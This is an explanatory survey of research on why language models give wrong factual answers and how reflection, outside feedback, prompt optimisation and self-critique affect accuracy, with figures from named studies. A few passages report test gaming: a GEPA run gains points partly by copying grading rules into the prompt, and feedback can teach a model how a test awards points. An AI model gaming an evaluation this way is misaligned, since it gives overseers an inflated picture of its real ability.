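The share of facts that appear only once matters because it can be used to estimate how many are missing altogether, not because facts that appear once are always forgotten. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of birthday statements are about people who appear only once, about a fifth of further statements from the same source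 will be about people who never appeared. A base model is trained to imitate text in which writers usually state a date and rarely admit ignorance, so it gives a date for these people too, and the date is almost always wrong.

In the formal version, let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model satisfies

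error ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text, and pre-training tends to make it small. With a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point. The bound holds for every training method. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that comes close to it, which would be impossible if one mention were too few to learn from.

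Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, which removes the false answer but does not supply the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this response because they score it no higher than a wrong guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Errors on repeated facts need another explanation, such as limited memory or a failure of recall.

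### Answers that a model recognises but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that a model holds but does not express. They gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and another language model marked them right or wrong. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, and in those cases the researchers added it.

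They then scored every answer on the list in two ways. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on separate questions to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal representation of the question and answer. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher.

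One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The list had two right and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring answers by the probability of writing them ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. The "True" question did so in five, and the probe in all eight.

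The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

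These results do not prove that the weights contain the whole answer, because recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Picking the right name from 1,000 candidates requires about 10 bits, and picking it from a million possible names requires about 20. A model that kept only half the information could pass the first test and fail the second. The results could also understate what the weights contain, since a better probe might find knowledge that this one missed.

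### The same fact asked in different ways

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a method that also works for models whose weights are private. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, when shown the passage leading up to it, usually supplied it without reasoning first. They counted it as known if the model usually answered each of four ordinary questions correctly. Two of these questions followed the article's order ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

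By this measure, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Model size affected storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

Models stored most rare facts but had trouble recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Stored facts were also harder to recall when questions were reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse, but in multiple-choice tests reverse questions were not clearly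 harder for any of the 13 models.

The definitions probably exaggerate the role of recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. The passage before the fact, typically about 100 words, also contains clues, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. Developers probably favour Wikipedia in pre-training, so the figure of 95–98% does not apply to the training text as a whole.

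In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer. For answers of two or more tokens, this clue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and 40–50% in all but the three weakest models. When a model had ranked the correct first token between second and fifth, the clue corrected about two thirds of the errors. When that token had ranked below the top thousand, the clue corrected fewer than a third. A random first token lowered accuracy.

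The first token also narrows down the possible answers, so some corrections may be lucky guesses, but two checks suggest that guessing doesn't explain them all. Without this token, the models could still solve most of the same questions in at least some attempts by reasoning first. They also continued a correct beginning more confidently than a wrong one with the same type of answer and the same initial probability. But trying different first characters without using the correct answer hardly improved accuracy, because the models still preferred their own wrong beginnings.

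Post-training can make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) fine-tuned a model on questions from a specialised field, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly, and the paper concludes that the model could still recognise facts it no longer recalled. The comparison is indirect because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA.

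### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Reasoning before answering helps models even on questions with no steps to work through, such as "who wrote this book?" *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested the same models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, scores for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Olmo 3 Think with 7 billion weights rose from 41.4% to 55.1% on TriviaQA. A model with 1.5 billion weights gained only about one point.

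Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, drew up to 100 answers per question from three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k at every k, and in some cases nearly doubled it at high k. It therefore did more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely, which is often all that reinforcement learning appears to do for maths problems. In SimpleQA-Verified, one of the two tests, about 90% of the questions required only a single fact, and the more complex ones did not benefit more.

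Part of the gain from reasoning came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. A single copy of the phrase helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra tokens for more internal computation. On SimpleQA-Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens, and repeating the phrase never helped as much as real reasoning.

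The rest came mainly from related facts that the model generated while reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k without any outside signal.

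Final answers were less accurate when the reasoning contained false statements. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts whose stated facts were all correct, and in 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the gap arises because hard questions cause both false statements and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this gain depends on information from outside the model, because the researchers checked the facts with a web search.

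Calderon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that reasoning helps models find stored facts. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not know directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. The training may matter, because prompting Gemma 3 models, which lack this training, to think step by step made them more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently.

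Reinforcement learning can improve recall further. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA's training questions, and its score on the test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant. This fits with most of these facts being missing from the weights, though they could also be stored but still too hard to recall.

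### Shares of error due to storage and recall

The methods give very different estimates of how many factual errors are failures of recall.

| Source | Method | Share of errors attributed to recall | Share attributed to storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Show the passage before the fact | Over 70% for GPT-5.2, with reasoning allowed | Under 30% |
| Sok and colleagues | Supply the first token | 40–50% in 13 of 16 models, less in the other three | Not measured |
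| Ma and Hewitt | Let GPT-OSS-20B reason first | About 27% on TriviaQA, 8% on Natural Questions | Not measured |
| *Inside-Out* | Let a probe choose from a list that includes the right answer | About 14% | Not measured |

The last two rows are net figures calculated from the published accuracies. In *Inside-Out*, for example, the models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time and the probe's choices 32.0%. That 10.8-point difference is about 14% of the original errors.

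Only Calderon and colleagues test for storage separately. In the other three rows, the remaining errors could be missing facts or stored facts that the method failed to retrieve. Clues can also produce lucky guesses, which would make the recall share too high. The models and questions also differ. *Inside-Out* used harder questions and much smaller models than GPT-5.2. Model size alone can change whether storage or recall failures are more common. The smallest Gemma 3 model had not stored 85% of the Wikipedia facts, so at least 85% of its errors were failures of storage.

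## Experiments with reflection that uses outside feedback

A model can fail on its first attempt at a problem it has the knowledge to solve. Several methods tell the model how the attempt went and let it try again, without changing its weights. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, in which the model also writes down a lesson from each failure.

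### The Reflexion loop

The model first attempts the task. An evaluator, which can be a program or another call to a language model, returns a result, often just a pass or a fail. The model reads its attempt and the result, and writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to change. The scaffold stores this explanation and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The scaffold usually keeps at most three explanations, because the prompt has a limited length. Everything the model learns is in these explanations, so without them it would behave as before.

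In 2023, GPT-4 solved 91.0% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with Reflexion and 80.1% without it. Earlier figures from the same team were 88% and 67%, so the gap shrank from 21 points to 11, mainly because the figure for GPT-4 alone rose. On 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, Reflexion raised the number solved from three (7.5%) to six (15%).

### Where the feedback entered

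In the programming tasks, the model wrote up to six of its own tests per problem, and an interpreter or compiler ran them. Shinn and colleagues ran the benchmark's hidden tests only on the final program, so they could report the result as pass@1.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the feedback came from the environment. In one example, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp there, and the simulation returned "Nothing happens." The lesson was that the lamp was on desk 1, and the next attempt succeeded. The scaffold identified failed attempts using either a language model's judgement or a simple rule, such as more than 30 actions without finishing. With the rule, the model completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than without lessons.

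HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and reported to the model whether they matched. Later researchers criticised this use of correct answers. GPT-4's score on 100 questions rose from 39% to 51% when it had to search for the articles, and from 68% to 80% when it received the relevant passages.

Such a verdict can give away the answer. When asked whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been in more bands, the model chose Doherty, and the verdict "incorrect" left only Craig. On its second attempt, the model counted seven bands for each man but still answered "Jonny Craig" and scored a point. But the verdicts do not explain the whole gain. When the model retried without lessons, it solved none of the questions it had failed. Showing it the previous attempt helped, and adding a written lesson raised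 the score by a further 8 points.

### One coding problem in two rounds

In one example from Shinn and colleagues, the model must write a program that takes two strings of brackets and returns "Yes" if joining them in some order makes every bracket match, and "No" otherwise. Suppose the model tests its program on `)(` and `()`. The right answer is "No", because neither `)(()` nor `())(` is properly matched.

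| Round | Step | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model writes a program that returns "Yes" if there are as many opening brackets as closing ones | Weights |
| 1 | The model writes a test that expects "No" for these two strings | Weights and the task description |
| 1 | The interpreter runs the program, which returns "Yes", so the test fails | Running the test |
| 1 | The model writes the lesson that equal counts are not enough, because the order of the brackets matters | Weights, prompted by the failed test |
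| 2 | The model writes a program that checks the order of the brackets in both joined strings | Weights and the stored lesson |
| 2 | The interpreter runs the new program, which returns "No", so the test passes | Running the test |

The outside feedback shows only that the program's output differs from what the model expected. The model still relies on its weights to diagnose and fix the problem. It could even have worked out the output itself by tracing the program step by step, just as it could work out the product of two numbers it had never seen multiplied, but the interpreter does this reliably.

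The model also wrote the expected answer. If it had written the test on the assumption that equal counts were enough, the expected answer would have been "Yes". The faulty program would then have passed, and the loop would have stopped.

Errors of this kind explain Reflexion's one loss in programming. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, it lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Programs that passed all of the model's own tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The tests also rejected correct programs. Programs that failed them were correct 40% of the time on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Rejecting a correct program does less harm than passing a wrong one, because the model may notice that the test is wrong and keep its program.

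### Removing parts of the loop

Shinn and colleagues tested parts of the loop separately on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. Without tests, the loop solved only 52%, because the model could not determine whether its program was already correct and broke some correct programs by continuing to edit them. With tests but no written lesson, the loop solved 60%, which suggests that the model had to describe the error in writing before it could use the test results. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, since a difference of eight percentage points is four problems.

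The loop also needs a capable model and useful feedback. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4-era agents did not improve after four attempts at 100 shopping requests, and the lessons they wrote were unhelpful. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the method works poorly on tasks that require very varied exploration.

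### Criticism supplied by tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used tools to check a model's answers. The model writes an answer and is then prompted to identify what is wrong with it. Before responding to that prompt, the model uses Google for a factual question or a Python interpreter for a maths program. For possibly offensive text, the scaffold uses Perspective, a service that scores toxicity. The model revises its answer using the result, for up to three or four rounds.

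Gou and colleagues also had the models criticise and revise their answers without the tools, to measure how much the tools contributed. The scores for factual questions measure word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over three datasets. The toxicity figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so lower is better.

| Task | Model | Before revision | Revised with tool | Revised without tool |
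|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | ChatGPT | 62.1 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Factual questions | text-davinci-003 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K maths problems | ChatGPT | 72.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K maths problems | text-davinci-003 | 70.1% | 72.2% | 68.3% |
| Toxicity | ChatGPT | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Toxicity | text-davinci-003 | 21.0% | 4.5% | 22.7% |

Most of the gain on factual questions and all of the gain on toxicity depended on the tools. The toxicity result is partly circular, because Perspective both supplied the criticism and scored the final text. In mathematics, ChatGPT kept most of its gain without the interpreter. An interpreter returns an error message or the value a program computes, but this output doesn't show whether the value answers the question.

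Gou and colleagues also tried revising only the wrong answers, which requires knowing the correct ones. ChatGPT then scored 83.9% on GSM8K, 5.7 points higher than without this restriction. The difference is roughly the share of problems on which unrestricted revision had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Besides identifying wrong answers, the criticism helped the models write better ones. Gou and colleagues compared this form of revision with generating several new answers to each factual question and keeping the one closest to the correct answer. Both methods used the correct answers, but revision did better by 4.5 percentage points for text-davinci-003 and 3.3 for ChatGPT.

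Reflexion and CRITIC show that a frozen model can improve a lot when it receives accurate outside feedback on its attempt, but they do not show that a model can find its own errors. Removing the tests from Reflexion turned a gain into a loss, and text-davinci-003 did not improve on factual questions without a search engine. The main exception is ChatGPT, which improved in mathematics without outside feedback.

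### Reflective search for better prompts

Reflexion's lessons apply to a single task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback from many tasks to improve a prompt that the model can then use on new tasks.

GEPA begins with a simple prompt and a set of example tasks, some for feedback and the rest for validation. In each round, it picks a prompt from its pool and runs the model on a few feedback tasks. Each scored run is called a rollout. A language model reads the prompt, the full record of each run, the scores, and any text the scoring produced, such as compiler errors or a list of unmet requirements, and then writes a revised prompt. GEPA tries the revised prompt on the same few tasks and discards it if the average score does not improve. Otherwise, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

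Always revising the prompt with the best average score can leave the search stuck on one approach. GEPA therefore records which prompts score highest on each validation task and removes any prompt that another one dominates. It then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt has the top score. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when always picking the best prompt. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

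The resulting prompts contain many specific lessons. One system searches Wikipedia twice before answering, and its original prompt for the second search only asked for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version added an instruction to search for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

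Feedback can also bring in knowledge that the model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip. Compiler errors triggered searches of the technical manuals. The programs' average use of the chip's vector units rose from 4.3% to 30.5%. A single prompt produced by this process reached 26.9% without further searches, because it already contained lessons from the manuals.

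### Prompt search compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2% on six benchmarks with its original prompts. The average rose to 48.9% with GRPO, which used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and to 54.9% with GEPA, which used an average of 3,936. Most of GEPA's rollouts only scored candidate prompts, and it needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on the feedback tasks to find its best prompts.

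The largest difference was on HotpotQA, where GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, raised the score by one point and GEPA raised it by 20. On the 2025 AIME, however, GRPO did better, raising the score from 27.3% to 38%, while GEPA raised it to 32%.

GEPA has an advantage per rollout partly because it can use all the text that the run and the scoring produce, not only the final reward. The reinforcement learning runs were also fairly short; Agrawal and colleagues note that other GRPO projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The comparison therefore shows that prompts can improve faster than weights, but not that they can ultimately improve further.

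Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including GEPA's lead author, concluded in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. Their method alternates between prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning, which updates the weights. They fitted curves to their results to estimate the accuracy at which each method would level off. The estimates for predicting program output were 47.4% for the combined method and 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone, and those for a difficult fact-checking task were 25.0% and 17.3%. The combined method also reached reinforcement learning's best score with between a third and about 70% as many training steps.

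Prompts have the advantage that they can be reused with other models. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, the model's average score rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it to 65.2%.

### Replications, failures and successors

Later experiments confirm that searching for prompts can help, but cast doubt on how much of the gain comes from reflection. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a simpler method that does not analyse failures. It shows a model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt, and keeps whichever prompt scores best on validation tasks. On GPT-4.1 mini, this method and GEPA both raised the average score on six benchmarks from 50.2% to 61.1%, but the simpler method used 55% fewer rollouts.

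The results varied by task. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by about 5 on LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method did better on following instructions, checking facts and protecting private information. The simpler method came within 1.3 points of GEPA on HotpotQA when given six times as many rollouts. Chen reports single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Reading the record of a failed run may help most when a task has several steps and any of them could have caused the failure.

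In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer open models. On 250 competition maths problems, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from writing answers in the form the automatic marker expected. GEPA did not improve either model on HotpotQA, and for Qwen it found nothing better than the original one-line prompt. Both models already scored above 80% on HotpotQA, so they had less room to improve than the models in the original experiments.

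Using many scored runs does not guarantee a better prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, a 2026 study of models that too readily endorse what users do, used GEPA to look for a prompt that would make Qwen3 8B's endorsements match those of human respondents. After about 8,000 scored runs, GEPA had found no prompt that improved on the original.

Missing knowledge is another obstacle. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026), a small study, found no gain from GEPA on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a financial analysis task, GEPA raised GPT-6's score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about a quarter of this gain came from copying the grading rules into the prompt. Feedback can therefore teach a model how a test awards points as well as how to do the task.

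Several successors to GEPA are designed to make better use of each rollout. *AdaGEPA* (2026) replaces at most one of the feedback tasks in each round with one that targets the current prompt's weaknesses, and reports higher average validation scores on six benchmarks. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) develops several revisions in parallel and runs 20 full validations instead of GEPA's 30. Its variants led in seven of ten model-dataset combinations. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) drops the repeated search and infers an improved prompt from one fixed set of rollouts.

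### Lessons kept in a file

SkillOpt, which Giummarra and colleagues also tested, stores lessons in a text file that the frozen model reads before every task. After each batch of attempts, another model proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements. SkillOpt accepts them only if the score on a separate selection set rises.

Harmful lessons can still pass this check. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the selection set from 62.0% to 77.6%, but lowered its score on 500 new questions from 82.2% to 78.9%. For DeepSeek, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits, an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers. This edit raised the selection score by 0.8 points but lowered the score on new questions by 6.2 points, because the longer answers matched the expected ones less closely.

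Chance alone could easily have produced a gain of 0.8 points. If SkillOpt tries k useless edits on the same n questions and keeps the best, the expected apparent gain is roughly

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the change in score from one question to the next. The formula assumes that the edits are independent and the errors roughly normal. For DeepSeek, σ was 0.323, n was 100 and k was 20, which gives an expected gain of 7.9 points even if none of the edits helps. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of n, halving it would take four times as many questions.

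## Experiments with self-critique that has no outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own work using only its weights, without tests, tools or correct answers. The review adds no new information, but the extra computation can still produce a right answer that the model missed the first time. Experiments since 2023 have found both large gains and large losses. Much of the variation depends on how good the first answer was and how easily the model could check it.

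### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method. One model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using that feedback. The prompts contain examples of feedback that names a specific problem and a way to fix it. For instance, if a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a slow loop, the feedback is to use the formula n(n+1)/2 instead. Each new prompt includes all the earlier answers and feedback. The process runs for up to four rounds and can end sooner if the model rates its answer as good enough.

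Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's gains varied widely from task to task.

| Task | Measure | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share of comparisons won with human judges | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a text that uses 20–30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
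| Speeding up programs | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Maths word problems | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

None of the three models gained more than 0.2 points in maths. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its maths answers was "everything looks good". The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

The quality of the feedback mattered more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT was asked to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On speeding up programs, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same three conditions. To check whether the benefit came only from producing more text, Madaan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's refined output with four separate first attempts. Human judges still preferred the refined version to all four.

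### Tests without the correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined why some earlier studies had found large gains in reasoning from self-correction. They had each model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched, as Reflexion had done on HotpotQA. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

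| Model | Test | First answer | Loop stops at the correct answer | No outside signal, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The stopping rule prevents the model from changing a correct answer, so the score cannot fall. It also lets guessing raise the score. CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, offers five options per question. A model that picked a new option at random after each wrong answer would correct half of its errors in two rounds. This would give GPT-3.5 a score of 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved by reviewing its answers.

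Without the stopping rule, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions in a sample of 200. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the feedback request with these two models, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

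One proposed explanation is that if the original prompt already draws out the best answer the model can give, a request to look for problems adds nothing useful and may push the model towards a different answer. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often related to the question, which makes them plausible replacements.

Self-critique can also improve results by supplying an instruction that the original prompt left unclear, as it did in Self-Refine's task of writing text that includes 20–30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. Madaan and colleagues reported that the method raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues explicitly told the model to include every concept, a single attempt covered 81.8% of them. Applying Self-Refine's correction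 step to these texts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

### Debate, revision and majority vote at equal cost

Reviewing an answer takes extra computation, which a model could instead use to make new attempts. The simplest way to combine several attempts is to take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared it with debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers and then answer again. They used three copies of ChatGPT on the full GSM8K test, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

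| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

Debate improved on a single answer, but voting improved on it more with the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works mainly as another way of finding agreement among several answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) cites a later theoretical result that supports this view. In a common form of debate, the probability the copies assign to the correct answer does not rise on average from one round to the next, so debate is not expected to help more than a vote.

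Mirzaei ran a stricter comparison that counted every token a method generated, including its critiques. The tests used three Qwen2.5 models and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question and used random subsets of them to estimate the accuracy of a majority vote for any number of tokens. This allowed a fair comparison between Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism and a majority vote that used the same number of tokens.

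| Weights | Test | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion | GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 billion | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six cases, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single answer but used about five or six times as many tokens. It was less accurate than voting by a statistically significant margin in three cases, including both with the largest model. None of the seven methods Mirzaei tested was reliably better than voting with the same amount of compute. Debate scored 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than voting, although none of those differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

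Another of Mirzaei's tests isolates the model's judgement. The model wrote eight answers and picked the best, and Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common of the eight. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-weight model scored 52.0% with its own choice and 69.3% with the most common answer. The 7-billion-weight model scored 71.3% and 72.7%, which are too close to distinguish. The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three quarters of the time. When it ran Reflexion without outside feedback, it never retried, because it judged all its answers to be correct.

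Other studies have reported better results for revision. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight solutions, revises each in four rounds, and then takes a majority vote. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% with an ordinary vote over eight solutions to 58.0%, and a maths-trained model with 7 billion weights from 79.0% to 81.6%. But each round of revision takes three calls to the model per solution, so the method makes 104 calls per problem, compared with eight for an ordinary vote. The critique also contributed little of the gain. When Bilal and colleagues removed it and kept the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%.

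*The Sequential Edge* (2025) did match the amount of computation. It reports that refining one answer in sequence beat voting among independent answers on GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, all more recent and mostly much larger than Mirzaei's models. Its method also gave more weight to answers the model was more certain of, so revision may not explain the whole advantage. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found clear gains from refinement mainly in models of middling ability, because the weakest model gained almost nothing and the strongest had little room to improve. Even the clear gains were small for the number of tokens used. In its tests of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, debate and voting were indistinguishable once both had large budgets.

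### Recovery and harm

Revision can correct wrong answers and spoil correct ones, so its net effect depends on how many answers are wrong and how many are correct at the start. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change for 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

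Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate h is the share of correct answers that it spoils. After revision, the correct answers consist of a(1 − h) that were right and stayed right, and (1 − a)r that were wrong and became right. Subtracting the original accuracy gives

change = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r − a = (1 − a)r − ah.

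On its first attempt, Llama-3.1-8B solved 230 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, or 17.4%. Revision corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (r = 35.0%) and made 44 of its 230 correct answers wrong (h = 19.1%). The net gain was 337 problems, or 25.5 percentage points.

With the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 90%, revision would be harmful. It would correct 35.0% of the 10% that were wrong, a gain of 3.5 points, and spoil 19.1% of the 90% that were right, a loss of 17.2 points. Accuracy would fall by about 13.7 points. Gains and losses balance when (1 − a)r = ah, which gives

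a = r/(r + h),

or about 65% for these rates. Below that accuracy revision helps, and above it revision hurts.

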